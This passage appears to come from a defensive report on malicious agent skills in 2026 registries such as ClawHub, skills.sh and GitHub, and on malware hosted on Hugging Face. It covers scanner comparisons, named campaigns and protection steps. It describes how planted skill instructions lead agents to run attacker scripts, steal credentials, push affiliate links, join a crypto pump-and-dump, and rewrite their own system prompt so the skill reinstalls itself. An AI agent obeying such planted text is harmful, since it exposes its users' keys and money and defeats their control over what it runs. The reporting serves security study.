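The documentation includes a test on csv-summarizer, a deliberately malicious skill from the security company Trail of Bits. Its stated purpose is to summarise a spreadsheet file, but it also prints the computer's environment variables, which often include secret keys. In the sample results, SkillSpector advised caution, while a Cisco scanner rated the skill safe and reported no problems.

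Later in the year, OpenClaw added Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, to ClawScan. OpenClaw's documentation page *Security Audits* now lists SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's own risk analysis as the parts of an audit. Another version of the page still includes VirusTotal as supporting evidence, so it is unclear how much VirusTotal contributes today.

Skill pages now show one of these results:

| Status | OpenClaw's explanation |
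|---|---|
| Pass | No visible problem above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings first; the skill may still be legitimate |
| Warn | Use extra caution because of a serious concern |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending | The audit has not finished |
| Error | The audit could not finish |

A separate risk level shows how much power the skill has. For example, a harmless tool that publishes posts from a user's account may have a "Review" status and medium risk.

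OpenClaw also tells users to consider a skill's downloads and stars, but these are weak evidence. In March, the security company Silverfort found a flaw that let anyone raise a skill's download count without logging in, and used it to push a data-leaking test skill to the top of ClawHub's rankings.

The current system has had technical problems too. A.I.G cannot read one type of compiled Python file, so ClawHub is rejecting every skill that contains one until Tencent fixes the scanner. OpenClaw is also investigating reviews that timed out, including one of a skill with just a single file of about eight kilobytes.

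According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, human moderators can hide a publisher's skills, hold back future releases for review or ban the account. They can also restore a skill after a false alarm.

### What got through

By April, many of the obvious malicious skills from the winter had disappeared, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Unit 42 reports that ClawHub had removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. Scanning can't account for all the deletions, because many came before it began.

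Tencent also found a skill that had passed ClawHub's checks even though it could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It posed as a data recovery tool, with professional documentation and plausible permissions. Its files contained no harmful commands, because the skill fetched them from the attacker's server when it ran. That server was no longer reachable, so Tencent built a substitute to demonstrate the attack. Tencent says A.I.G rated the skill high-risk, but Tencent makes A.I.G and was promoting it.

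The same article gives figures for the harm done by ClawHavoc, which the companies that first examined the campaign did not provide. Tencent says there were 247,000 "confirmed installations" and that attackers stole $2.3 million in cryptocurrency, but it gives no source for either number. The installation figure is hard to reconcile with OpenSourceMalware's count of almost 7,000 downloads for the largest malicious account.

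Unit 42's study is the most detailed check on ClawHub's screening between February and May 2026. It found five harmful skills that users could still download:

| Skill | What it did | Result of ClawHub's checks |
|---|---|---|
| ai-tradingview-assistant-for-macos | Led to a Mac infostealer | Pass |
| tradingview-ai-indicator-assistant | Led to the same infostealer | No verdict, or Review |
| omnicogg | Led to AMOS | VirusTotal found nothing; ClawScan passed it or was still reviewing it |
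| money-radar | Hid affiliate sales in financial advice | Not blocked |
| letssendit | Used agents to manipulate a cryptocurrency token | Not blocked |

Unit 42's text and screenshots disagree on ClawScan's results for the second and third skills, possibly because the status changed during the study.

Screening failed most clearly with the two TradingView skills. They used a type of fake prerequisite that security companies had described in detail three months earlier, and one of them still received a Pass.

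Omnicogg's author built it so that many scanners would skip the malicious part. Another security company, JFrog, publicly exposed the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. It used the same command server as the winter campaign. Someone could have identified it by reading JFrog's report or simply searching all the files for that server's address, so the long delay was a failure of follow-up as well as scanning.

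The last two skills didn't install malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the agent downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Its instructions were to always recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill, so ClawHub could not know in advance what the agent would recommend.

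Unit 42 describes the letssendit skill as a pump-and-dump scheme. The skill directed many users' agents to pool their cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the publisher could buy a new token at its lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. The publisher could then sell at a higher price and leave those buyers with the losses. Unit 42 does not say how many agents took part or how much money was involved.

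OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

The five misses aren't enough to calculate ClawHub's miss rate, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many malicious skills ClawHub blocked in the same months. If these five were the only misses, the rate would be 1% if ClawHub had blocked 495 others, but 50% if it had blocked five. Unit 42 also doesn't report how many skills it examined, and it may not have found every malicious skill that got through. Its parent company sells protection against such skills, although the five examples are specific enough for others to check.

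### Why the scanners rarely agree

Koc and colleagues compared the results of ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skills at the end of May. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, more than half the registry. For 82% of those skills, only one scanner raised a flag. All three flagged 468.

| Scanner | Skills it flagged | Share of all skills | Of the 206 skills ClawScan called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
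| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 150 |
| OpenClaw's rule-based scanner | 4,434 | 6.6% | 26 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 14 |

The researchers measured the overlap between two scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. Of the 9,073 skills that VirusTotal or the rule-based scanner flagged, both flagged 586, an overlap of 6.5%. The highest overlap for any pair was 10.4%.

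This measure makes SkillSpector look worse than it should, because SkillSpector flagged so many skills. Even if it had flagged everything that VirusTotal did, the overlap would have been only 16%. It actually flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged. But a scanner that picked half the registry at random would have flagged about half of them, so the agreement was still weak. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and found that no pair of scanners scored above 0.082.

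The scanners' results differ mainly because they check for different things. SkillSpector mostly reports how much power a skill has and whether its author has explained that power properly. It gave a score of 100 to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, although ClawScan classified the skill as clean. VirusTotal is much better at finding known malware, but an antivirus engine cannot detect whether a skill's instructions request too much access.

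ClawScan called 206 skills malicious, including 50 that none of the three scanners flagged. For those 50, it relied on other information, such as who had published the skill. Its "malicious" label also covers some skills that may not harm the person who installs them, such as a browser tool whose author advertises ways around websites' bot checks.

The study measures agreement, not accuracy, because nobody had checked all the verdicts by hand. The documentation for the ClawScan software nevertheless cites it as evidence that several scanners and an AI judge work "better than relying on any single scanner". The study did not test that claim, though it is plausible because each scanner has different weaknesses. Everyone who wrote the study works for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, which run the system.

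A separate comparison found a similar pattern. In *Context Matters* (2026), two scanners agreed on 1,629 skills, but all five agreed on only 33.

### How accurate are the scanners?

To measure a scanner's accuracy, researchers need skills they already know to be malicious or harmless. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested ClawScan and VirusTotal on 78 ClawHub skills they considered malicious and 22 they considered harmless. Zhuang and colleagues ran three kinds of scanner on the skills in their AgentTrap test before any agent used them.

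Other researchers tested their own scanners. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) tested one on the 5,520 cases in SkillTrustBench and on a sample of 1,000 skills from Guo and colleagues' MalSkillBench. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) tested another, SkillFortify, on 540 skills.

| Source | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
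| Hossain and colleagues | ClawScan | 29 of 78 (37%) | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| Hossain and colleagues | VirusTotal | 15 of 78 (19%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Zhuang and colleagues | VirusTotal | 0 of 91 | 0 of 50 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Search for suspicious text patterns | 31 of 91 (34%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Language model | 80 of 91 (88%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| *Scan Before You Install* | Its own, on SkillTrustBench | 95% | 7.1% |
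| *Scan Before You Install* | Its own, on MalSkillBench | 91% | 1.2% |
| *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* | SkillFortify | 250 of 270 (93%) | 0 of 270 |

ClawScan's 37% is the only figure here for ClawHub's own review system, and it probably understates how well ClawScan detects deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues call all 78 skills "confirmed-malicious", but their own system found enough evidence to label only six of them malicious and labelled the other 72 suspicious. One of their main examples, a social media skill that doesn't check what users type, looks more like careless programming than an attack. ClawScan did especially badly on prompt injection, flagging 3 of 19 skills.

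VirusTotal scored zero in the AgentTrap test because antivirus companies had no earlier record of the test skills, which the researchers had built themselves. The language model did far better because it could judge what the skills' instructions would lead an agent to do.

However, results from language models depend heavily on which one is used. When Hossain and colleagues ran their own system with four models, it found problems in from 35% to 95% of the same skills. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), the source of SkillTrustBench, also reports that A.I.G's false alarms varied widely between models. With the best models, A.I.G caught nearly all the malicious skills.

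OpenClaw uses part of SkillTrustBench to test changes to ClawScan. A.I.G sorts its findings into the same nine threat categories as SkillTrustBench, so the test may favour A.I.G over scanners that define threats differently.

A detector that works on one collection of skills may not work on another. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combined 13 public sources into a set of 9,740 skills and tested detectors on sources excluded from their training data. The trained detectors flagged too many harmless skills from these new sources. Existing scanners had fewer false alarms, but largely because they missed more of the malicious skills.

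### Small error rates in a large registry

ClawHub had 67,453 skills at the end of May. Suppose that 600 of them were malicious, which is close to the 627 that Zhao and colleagues confirmed in a collection of about the same size. The other 66,853 would be harmless.

The two results from *Scan Before You Install* would then have these consequences:

| | With the SkillTrustBench rates | With the MalSkillBench rates |
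|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught | 570 | 546 |
| Malicious skills missed | 30 | 54 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 4,720 | 802 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | 11% | 41% |

With the first set of rates, almost nine out of ten flagged skills would be harmless, even though the scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones. In the SkillTrustBench test, 97% of the flags were correct. The results differ because about 70% of the cases in the part of the benchmark used for the *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* are malicious or suspicious, compared with less than 1% of the skills in this example.

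Checking the 4,720 false alarms at ten minutes each would take one person almost 800 hours. OpenClaw said in June that it was scanning thousands of new releases daily. At a false-alarm rate of 7.1%, every thousand harmless releases would add about 71 false alarms.

SkillFortify flagged none of 270 harmless skills, but with a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%. In this example, that would mean more than 900 false alarms. The researchers generated the harmless skills for the test, and real ones may be harder to judge.

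ClawHub has already had trouble with false alarms. Steinberger reported that the team closed more than 700 moderation cases in about a month in the spring, including around 460 appeals from authors whose skills the automated system had wrongly marked as suspicious. Blocking every suspicious skill would have removed many legitimate ones, so ClawHub left suspicious skills available with a warning. By the end of May, ClawScan had marked 38% of the registry as suspicious, and users who saw warnings that often would have had little reason to take any one seriously.

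## Have malicious skills spread beyond ClawHub?

Malicious skills appeared outside ClawHub from the start. Trend Micro found that the attackers behind the winter campaign also uploaded skills to another registry, SkillsMP. By July 2026 criminals were also using GitHub and skills.sh, a registry that the web company Vercel runs for many kinds of agent. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports more than a million skills on skills.sh, about 15 times as many as ClawHub had that summer.

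An operation called FakeGit used more repositories than any of these. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counts about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools), and these appeared over 600 times in public AI registries. According to The Hacker News (2026), their ZIP files installed SmartLoader, a program that fetches other malware such as the infostealer StealC. Most of the 7,600 repositories did not pose as AI add-ons, so many of FakeGit's 14 million recorded downloads probably did not involve skills.

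### Harmless copies that became malicious

In August the security company Zenity described a campaign on skills.sh in which someone using the GitHub name karli-paperclip imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that on 2 July the attacker registered a web address resembling Paperclip's and made a full copy of Paperclip's code on GitHub. The copy included the real project's set of useful skills, which were gaining installs on skills.sh by 5 July.

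At that point the skills were harmless. On 6 July the attacker added malicious code to the copied program, and on 11 July put the same malicious setup guide in seven places among the skills. The skills had been on the registry for only six days, though The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* says the trick was patience. A user who checked them in the first week would have found nothing wrong, whereas the ClawHub skills usually had the fake prerequisite in plain view.

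The main text of each skill still described legitimate work. If Paperclip was missing, the text directed the agent to the setup guide. In that guide, the attacker claimed that the copied version was the only supported one and told the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server. Skill authors often split long instructions into several files so that the agent opens each one only when needed. In these skills, splitting the instructions also hid the attack from anyone who read only SKILL.md. Some of the skills referred the agent to one another, so a skill with no harmful command could still lead the agent to a skill that had one.

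The Paperclip script looked for credentials in 127 places on a Mac or Linux computer and 108 on a Windows PC. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, .env files and the settings of AI coding tools, then sent them to the attacker. AMOS, used in the ClawHub campaign, mostly took browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and needed the victim's Mac password. The Paperclip script didn't need a password because it read ordinary files that the agent could already open.

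Zenity's researchers ran the skills with a live agent in a sealed environment and saw the script arrive and collect credentials. An agent could therefore carry out this attack without a person pasting anything into Terminal, although the test doesn't show how often that happened to real users.

The same attacker also put a similar infostealer in two Python packages on PyPI. Security researchers spotted the first package in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed malicious on skills.sh for three weeks and were still on its trending list when Zenity noticed them late on 1 August.

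### Why 1.7 million installs is not 1.7 million victims

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* includes both that number and the word "victims" in its headline, but reports that Zenity could not tell how many people the attack had affected.

The registry counts installs rather than people, and the 1.7 million is a sum over several skills. On 11 July, six of the skills had 46,600 installs in total. The leading one had 7,800, about a sixth of that, so the six counts must have been almost equal. By August, individual skills had close to 300,000 installs each. The simplest explanation is that people usually installed the whole set, so each installation added about six to the total. That would mean there were roughly 300,000 installations.

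Even 300,000 is probably much higher than the number of victims. One developer can install the same skills on several machines, and an automated build system can reinstall them each time it runs. Some installs date from before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. People who already had the real Paperclip running might never have prompted the agent to open the setup guide. Zenity advises users to assume a compromise if the malware ran, and otherwise to treat an installation as an exposure and investigate it.

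The attacker could also have inflated the counter. In May, a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports suspicions that most of this popularity was artificial, and the project had only 667 likes. Nobody has shown that the same happened with the Paperclip skills, but one of them already had 2,264 installs on 5 July, which is a lot for a three-day-old copy from an unknown account.

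Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills, listings and repositories from their sites within 12 hours of Zenity reporting the campaign. That was much faster than ClawHub's response in February. The removal did not affect skills already on users' machines or instructions that other people had copied into their own repositories.

Zenity, which sells security software for agents, had also found dozens of other dangerous skills in public registries. Zenity (2026) reports that more than 30% of them got Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run an attacker's files. One skill told the agent to change its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Another replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with itself. A third had more than 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months. Zenity's announcement does not give the number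 of skills tested, so the findings can't be compared with the percentages of malicious skills that researchers measured on ClawHub.

### TrojanPony

On 26 November AIR Security described a campaign it calls TrojanPony, which spread Windows malware through fake coding skills. Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir* reports that a GitHub account named 0xwilliamortiz published them between 26 July and 1 August. The attacker took popular skills and offered "improved" versions. One was ponytail, which makes a coding agent write as little code as possible. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports nine copied skills. The fakes did the same job as the originals, whereas many of the ClawHub skills had no working function.

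The malware was inside the skill folder. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes how each fake included a renamed copy of the genuine updater for Notepad++, a text editor. The updater is harmless and has a valid digital signature, but it loads a library (a file of shared code) from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one. Ponytail-improved started the updater during installation. Another fake, agents-council, started it every time the agent used the skill.

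The malicious library set Microsoft Defender to ignore several folders and then installed MopsStealer. Despite its name, MopsStealer is a trojan that downloads other components, one of which steals passwords and other credentials. It poses as a Windows process and uses four scheduled tasks to keep running after a restart. Because the skill included the library, the attacker didn't need a fake prerequisite or a credulous user. But a program file is fairly conspicuous in a folder of writing instructions for an agent, and Mac users were not at risk.

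AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware on 26 November:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Forks (copies) of the fake skills | 413 |
| A fake PC version of the game GTA VI, with 50 copies by bots | 51 |
| A real developer's repositories | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) points out that 487 is the number of repositories, not of infected computers or people. Nor is it the number of different skills, since three fakes, ponytail-improved, ratchet and humanizer-cli, account for 277 of the 413 forks. As on ClawHub, hundreds of copies came from a few originals, but here the attacker did not necessarily make the copies.

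The attacker's account has disappeared, but the forks belong to other accounts and stayed online. Some of the forks' owners may be developers who liked the skill and could have infected themselves. Others may be bots, like the 50 accounts that copied the fake game within seven minutes. Five of the fake skills also appeared on GitHub's trending lists, with a combined 2,482 stars. AIR thinks the attacker very probably bought most of those stars.

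The 20 real repositories, including learning-cmake, which had about 3,300 stars, belong to a developer known as Akagi201. The attacker used a stolen GitHub token, a code that gives access to an account, to add the malware to them. The attacker also added an automatic job that sent secret keys from the repositories to a Telegram chat. So TrojanPony has an identifiable victim, unlike the ClawHub campaign. The coverage doesn't explain how the attacker got the token, and it may not have come from a MopsStealer infection.

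### The listing with three passes

AIR also found the fake ponytail skill on skills.sh, where it had passed security audits by Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. It was still listed three days later, when Steffen Zahn checked the site while researching *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*. The listing still showed an installation command, but the command may no longer have worked because its source was the deleted GitHub account.

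A harmful program in the folder should be easier to detect than a ClawHub-style instruction to download something from elsewhere. The signed updater may have helped the skill pass, because the suspicious code was in a separate library, but none of the coverage explains what the three scanners examined. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络* (2026), nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal by 26 November. ClawHub's February procedure would have sent them there automatically, but that would not have guaranteed detection.

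Zahn notes that researchers at Trail of Bits had already used standard tricks in June to get past the scanners then built into skills.sh, usually in less than an hour. The fake skill appeared on GitHub the following month.

### Hugging Face as a place to store malware

When Acronis reported the 575 ClawHub skills in April, it also described two campaigns that used Hugging Face. Neither campaign involved skills or depended on an AI agent or on anyone running an AI model, though the press often covered the attacks on the two sites as one story.

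The first campaign, which Acronis calls ITHKRPAW, targeted financial organisations in Vietnam in January, according to Cyber Security News. Opening a malicious Windows shortcut file led the victim's computer to a script on Cloudflare Workers, a service for running small programs on Cloudflare's network. The script then downloaded malware from a dataset page on Hugging Face and opened a picture of a cat to distract the victim. Acronis has moderate confidence that a language model wrote the script, because of its Vietnamese comments.

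In the second campaign, FAKESECURITY, a script on the victim's computer fetched another script from Hugging Face. The malware removed the mark that Windows puts on files from the internet, which avoids a warning from the SmartScreen filter. AMOS's installer removed the equivalent mark on Macs. The FAKESECURITY malware then injected code into explorer.exe and left a file that posed as Windows Security.

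Attackers have long kept malware on well-known file-sharing and code-sharing sites because companies' security software is less likely to block them. They used Hugging Face this way here, as they used GitHub to host the Windows archives in the ClawHub campaign. SecurityWeek reports that the two Hugging Face campaigns led to infostealers, trojans and other malware for Windows, Linux and Android, but doesn't give the number of downloads or victims for either.

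The Next Web (2026) argued in May that attacks on ClawHub and Hugging Face were "different in technique but identical in logic", because both exploit developers' trust in shared resources. This applies fairly well to malicious AI models, which people download on purpose, but less well to ITHKRPAW, because an employee who opened the shortcut file did not have to trust Hugging Face or even know about it.

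Some later attacks on Hugging Face closely resemble malicious skills. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) covers five models that the company malspark found in November. Three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". The other two had a trojan attached to the model file. The five models had 2,428 downloads, which malspark described in its headline as "2400+ Victims". But 1,946 of those downloads were of the two models with the trojan, which had nothing to start it until 26 November, the day before the count.

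### Common methods, but no known link between the attackers

| Campaign | Lure | Dates in 2026 | Malware | Published measure of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Cryptocurrency, YouTube and finance skills | From late January | AMOS, Windows trojans, a cryptominer | Almost 7,000 downloads for the largest account |
| Paperclip copies | A real tool's own skills | 2 July to 2 August | A script that steals developers' credentials | 1.7 million installs, with much double counting |
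| TrojanPony | "Improved" coding skills, later fake apps and a game | From late July | MopsStealer | 487 repositories |
| ITHKRPAW and FAKESECURITY | A shortcut file and a script | January for ITHKRPAW | Infostealers, trojans and loaders | None |

The reach figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the campaigns.

The lures changed over the year. The winter attackers mostly invented skills for people with cryptocurrency, while the summer attackers copied real tools that programmers already wanted. A programmer's keys can give an attacker access to a company's servers or, as with Akagi201, to repositories that thousands of other people trust. Both summer campaigns produced skills that worked, or at least looked like the genuine ones, so checking whether a skill does what it promises is a poor test of safety.

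A shared server would be the most obvious sign that the same people were involved, and one such link exists within ClawHub. In February, someone posted fake troubleshooting tips as comments under popular, legitimate skills. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* (2026) reports that the command in the comments fetched AMOS from an address already linked to ClawHavoc. ClawHub's new scanning could not catch the comments because it checked only skills.

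No published account reports a similar connection between ClawHavoc and the Paperclip copies, TrojanPony or the Hugging Face campaigns. The Paperclip attacker used a newly registered domain, and TrojanPony used its own servers. AIR names no attacker, and the adversary field is empty in *Poisoning the well*, OffSeq's threat database entry on Acronis's findings.

FAKESECURITY and the ClawHub cryptominer both injected code into explorer.exe, and the cryptominer and TrojanPony both used Defender exclusions and scheduled tasks. These methods are too common to identify the attackers. The fake OpenAI privacy tool, for example, also used Defender exclusions and a scheduled task. The Paperclip and TrojanPony attackers were both active on GitHub and skills.sh in late July, but their malware had little in common.

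One group could still be behind several of the campaigns, since renting a new server and opening a new account are cheap. But the different malware and targets make it more likely that separate criminals noticed the same opportunity.

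## What protects people who install agent skills?

Most of the malicious skills on ClawHub could not infect people who refused to install the extra program the skills required. Few legitimate skills need risky extra software, so people who refuse it can still use most of them. Refusing was less useful against the summer campaigns, in which the agent installed the program itself or the malware was already in the skill folder. Limiting what the agent can access helps against both kinds of attack, but it takes more work.

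### Before installation

OpenSourceMalware published a list of warning signs with its February findings. They include a required program from GitHub, an encoded command, a command that contacts a bare IP address, a password-protected ZIP file, an urgent warning about a "required" tool, a misspelt name and a new publisher account.

Some of these signs are stronger than others. An encoded command or a locked archive rarely has a legitimate purpose in a skill, but every honest author starts with a new account, and some good skills need another program.

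Users can check for these signs in a minute or two if they are in SKILL.md. In the Paperclip copies they were in a separate setup guide, so a user would have had to open every file. Unit 42 recommends auditing a skill's source files line by line and checking who published it. Reading the files can catch what scanners miss. VirusTotal passed omnicogg, for example, although the malicious command was at the very start of one of its text files. But many OpenClaw users cannot read code, and TrojanPony's malicious library was a compiled file that even a programmer could not read directly.

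A skill can pass review and still become harmful if it relies on instructions hosted elsewhere. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 experiment in which AIR Security published a skill that sent the agent to a documentation page its researchers controlled. The researchers added malicious instructions to that page only after a community repository had reviewed and accepted the skill. Every scanner they tried had passed the skill, and they gained control of more than 26,000 agents. AIR also examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, about 12%, relied on outside instructions that someone could change later.

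A company can keep a list of approved skills instead of leaving the decision to individual users. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends restricting sources and publishers, fixing the version of each approved skill and reviewing updates. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests looking for public source code, a known publisher and verifiable records of how the software was built. An approved list would have excluded the unknown accounts behind the ClawHub campaign. However, someone has to review the skills, and users have to wait for new ones. A list also offers less protection when an attacker takes over a trusted developer's account, as happened to Akagi201.

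Pinning a skill to a specific version keeps the reviewed files in place until someone approves an update. A user who had pinned a Paperclip copy before 11 July would not have received the malicious setup guide. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious, and it doesn't cover anything the skill downloads. In January, SafeDep researchers demonstrated an attack through a script that named a Python package without a version number. An attacker could later publish a malicious version of the package, and the script would install it even though the skill's own files hadn't changed. Skill authors can prevent this with almost no effort by naming an exact version.

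### During use

Microsoft wrote in February that OpenClaw was "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". It advised anyone who still wanted to test the agent to use a separate physical device or a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. It also advised giving the agent its own accounts and no sensitive data, and expecting to wipe and rebuild the machine. A separate machine doesn't stop malware from running, but an infostealer would find no browser passwords or wallets on it. The owner has to set up and maintain a second system.

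IMDA gives similar advice but warns that basic containers may not be enough. A container is a lighter form of isolation that shares the core of the host computer's operating system, and malware can sometimes escape from it.

The machine can also be temporary. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes Moltworker, software from the internet company Cloudflare that runs OpenClaw in a small virtual machine. When the task ends, Moltworker discards the virtual machine and any malware running on it. However, it keeps some data in separate storage between restarts, so altered instructions could survive if they were saved there. In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of a lighter option, which runs an agent's code in its own process with restricted access to files and the network.

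The best test of more secure versions of OpenClaw had mixed results. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attacks on OpenClaw and two more secure versions, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five models. They planted fake credentials and checked nine routes by which these could leak. With GPT-5.4, SeClaw reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 22%, partly because it lacks some features, such as the loader for plugins that come with skills. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was near 22% on every system, so the more secure versions made almost no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw in two of the four categories of attack.

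OpenClaw's *Security*, in a version from late November 2026, describes the software's defaults as conservative. For example, the agent's gateway normally accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels make an unknown sender pair with the agent first. These defaults restrict strangers, but they don't protect an owner who installs a malicious skill.

Owners have to change OpenClaw's default settings to be better protected. OpenClaw advises people to start with "the smallest access that still works" and provides a strict sample configuration in which the agent can send messages but cannot run commands or use files. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a test by Shan and colleagues in which the default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. Zheng and colleagues offer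 a skill that changes the most important settings automatically, which is convenient but requires people who can't judge whether a skill is safe to trust another one.

VirusTotal recommends short-lived keys that work only for the current task. IMDA also recommends that the agent never hold the real key. Instead, the agent sends its request with a placeholder, and a separate service replaces it with a key from a secure store. The weather skill rankaj, which copied OpenClaw's .env file, would then have stolen only placeholders. A malicious skill could still misuse an account through the agent while the connection was open. This setup needs extra software, so it suits companies better than individuals.

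OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for handling commands: block them all, run only those on a list, ask about any not on the list, have an automatic reviewer consider those first, or run everything without asking. If a command needs approval and nobody can answer the prompt, OpenClaw refuses it by default. One option automatically allows programs named by installed skills. Cautious users should leave it off, because a malicious skill's author could influence the list of allowed programs. An approved command can change any file it has access to. OpenClaw recommends sandboxing and a separate machine where a strong barrier is necessary.

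A filter on outgoing traffic that allows connections only to approved addresses can stop malware from downloading its next part or uploading stolen data. IMDA says the filter must be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can switch the filter off is not contained. Attackers get around such filters by using services that people already need, such as GitHub and Telegram.

Monitoring the agent's own actions cannot replace a filter. In February, Mitiga Labs published a test skill that copied a developer's entire project to an outside server within four user interactions. According to Li and colleagues, the audit log was empty afterwards. A network traffic log kept outside the agent would be more likely to show the transfer.

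### VirusTotal's plug-in

On 16 April, a VirusTotal researcher described VT-Sentinel, a plug-in that adds virus scanning to OpenClaw. *VirusTotal Inside the Agent Loop* (2026) calls it a community project, not an official release. The researcher's personal AI agent published the plug-in from its own GitHub account.

VT-Sentinel monitors the agent's workspace and the downloads and temporary folders. It checks new files with VirusTotal, and it can quarantine known malware and block suspicious programs from running. This adds a check for malware that the registry's screening missed.

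To protect private text, the plug-in doesn't upload SKILL.md or other instruction files by default. It only looks up their digital fingerprints, so a malicious SKILL.md that VirusTotal has never seen would pass. It also asks for consent before uploading an unknown archive. The announcement includes no test results.

### After a suspected infection

The first step is to disconnect the computer from the network. This cuts off an attacker who is using a trojan or reverse shell and interrupts any upload still in progress. It can't recover data that AMOS has already sent.

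OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells users to stop OpenClaw, close outside access to it, replace its credentials, and check the logs and session histories. Users should copy the logs before restarting because, according to IMDA, OpenClaw keeps them by default in a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart. The guide covers break-ins to OpenClaw itself and has no steps for removing malware from the rest of the computer.

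Deleting the skill is not enough, because in most of these attacks it was only the means of delivery. Several things can remain:

| What may remain | Where it occurred | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A separate malicious program | Fake-prerequisite skills | Remove it with antivirus software or reinstall the system |
| Scheduled jobs | Fake updaters, the cryptominer, MopsStealer | Delete jobs that the malware created |
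| Antivirus exclusions | The cryptominer, MopsStealer | Remove them, then scan again |
| An attacker's login key | evilweather | Delete unfamiliar keys |
| Added text in SOUL.md or AGENTS.md | devinism | Compare the files with a clean copy |
| Stolen passwords and keys | Infostealers | Replace them from a clean device |

The scan will skip excluded locations unless the exclusions are removed first. Microsoft also advises checking online accounts for new access permissions, which an attacker can use without keeping anything on the computer.

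OpenSourceMalware gives quick checks for the early skills. Mac users can search their command history for the campaign's server and file names, and Windows users can look for the fake AuthTool program. A match is strong evidence of an infection, but a computer with no match may still be infected, because the names differ between samples and an infostealer that runs only once may leave few traces.

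The surest remedy is to erase the machine and reinstall everything. This can take a day or more on a person's main computer but is routine on a disposable virtual machine. Microsoft notes that a backup of OpenClaw's workspace leaves out credentials, while a backup of the full OpenClaw folder includes them. Restoring a backup made after the infection may also bring back the attacker's changes to the agent's instructions.

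Victims should use a clean device to replace every credential the malware could read: browser and keychain passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and the keys to AI and messaging services. On an infected computer, the Windows trojan could record the new passwords as they typed them. They should also sign out of all sessions, since a stolen browser cookie can sometimes keep working after a password change. A cryptocurrency wallet's recovery phrase can't be changed, so the owner has to create a new wallet and move the money.

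IMDA recommends replacing credentials as soon as a skill turns out to be malicious, without waiting for signs of theft. But users may have to find out for themselves that a skill is malicious. Li and colleagues point out that although a registry can remove a listing, the skill format provides no way to withdraw copies already installed.

### What registries could change

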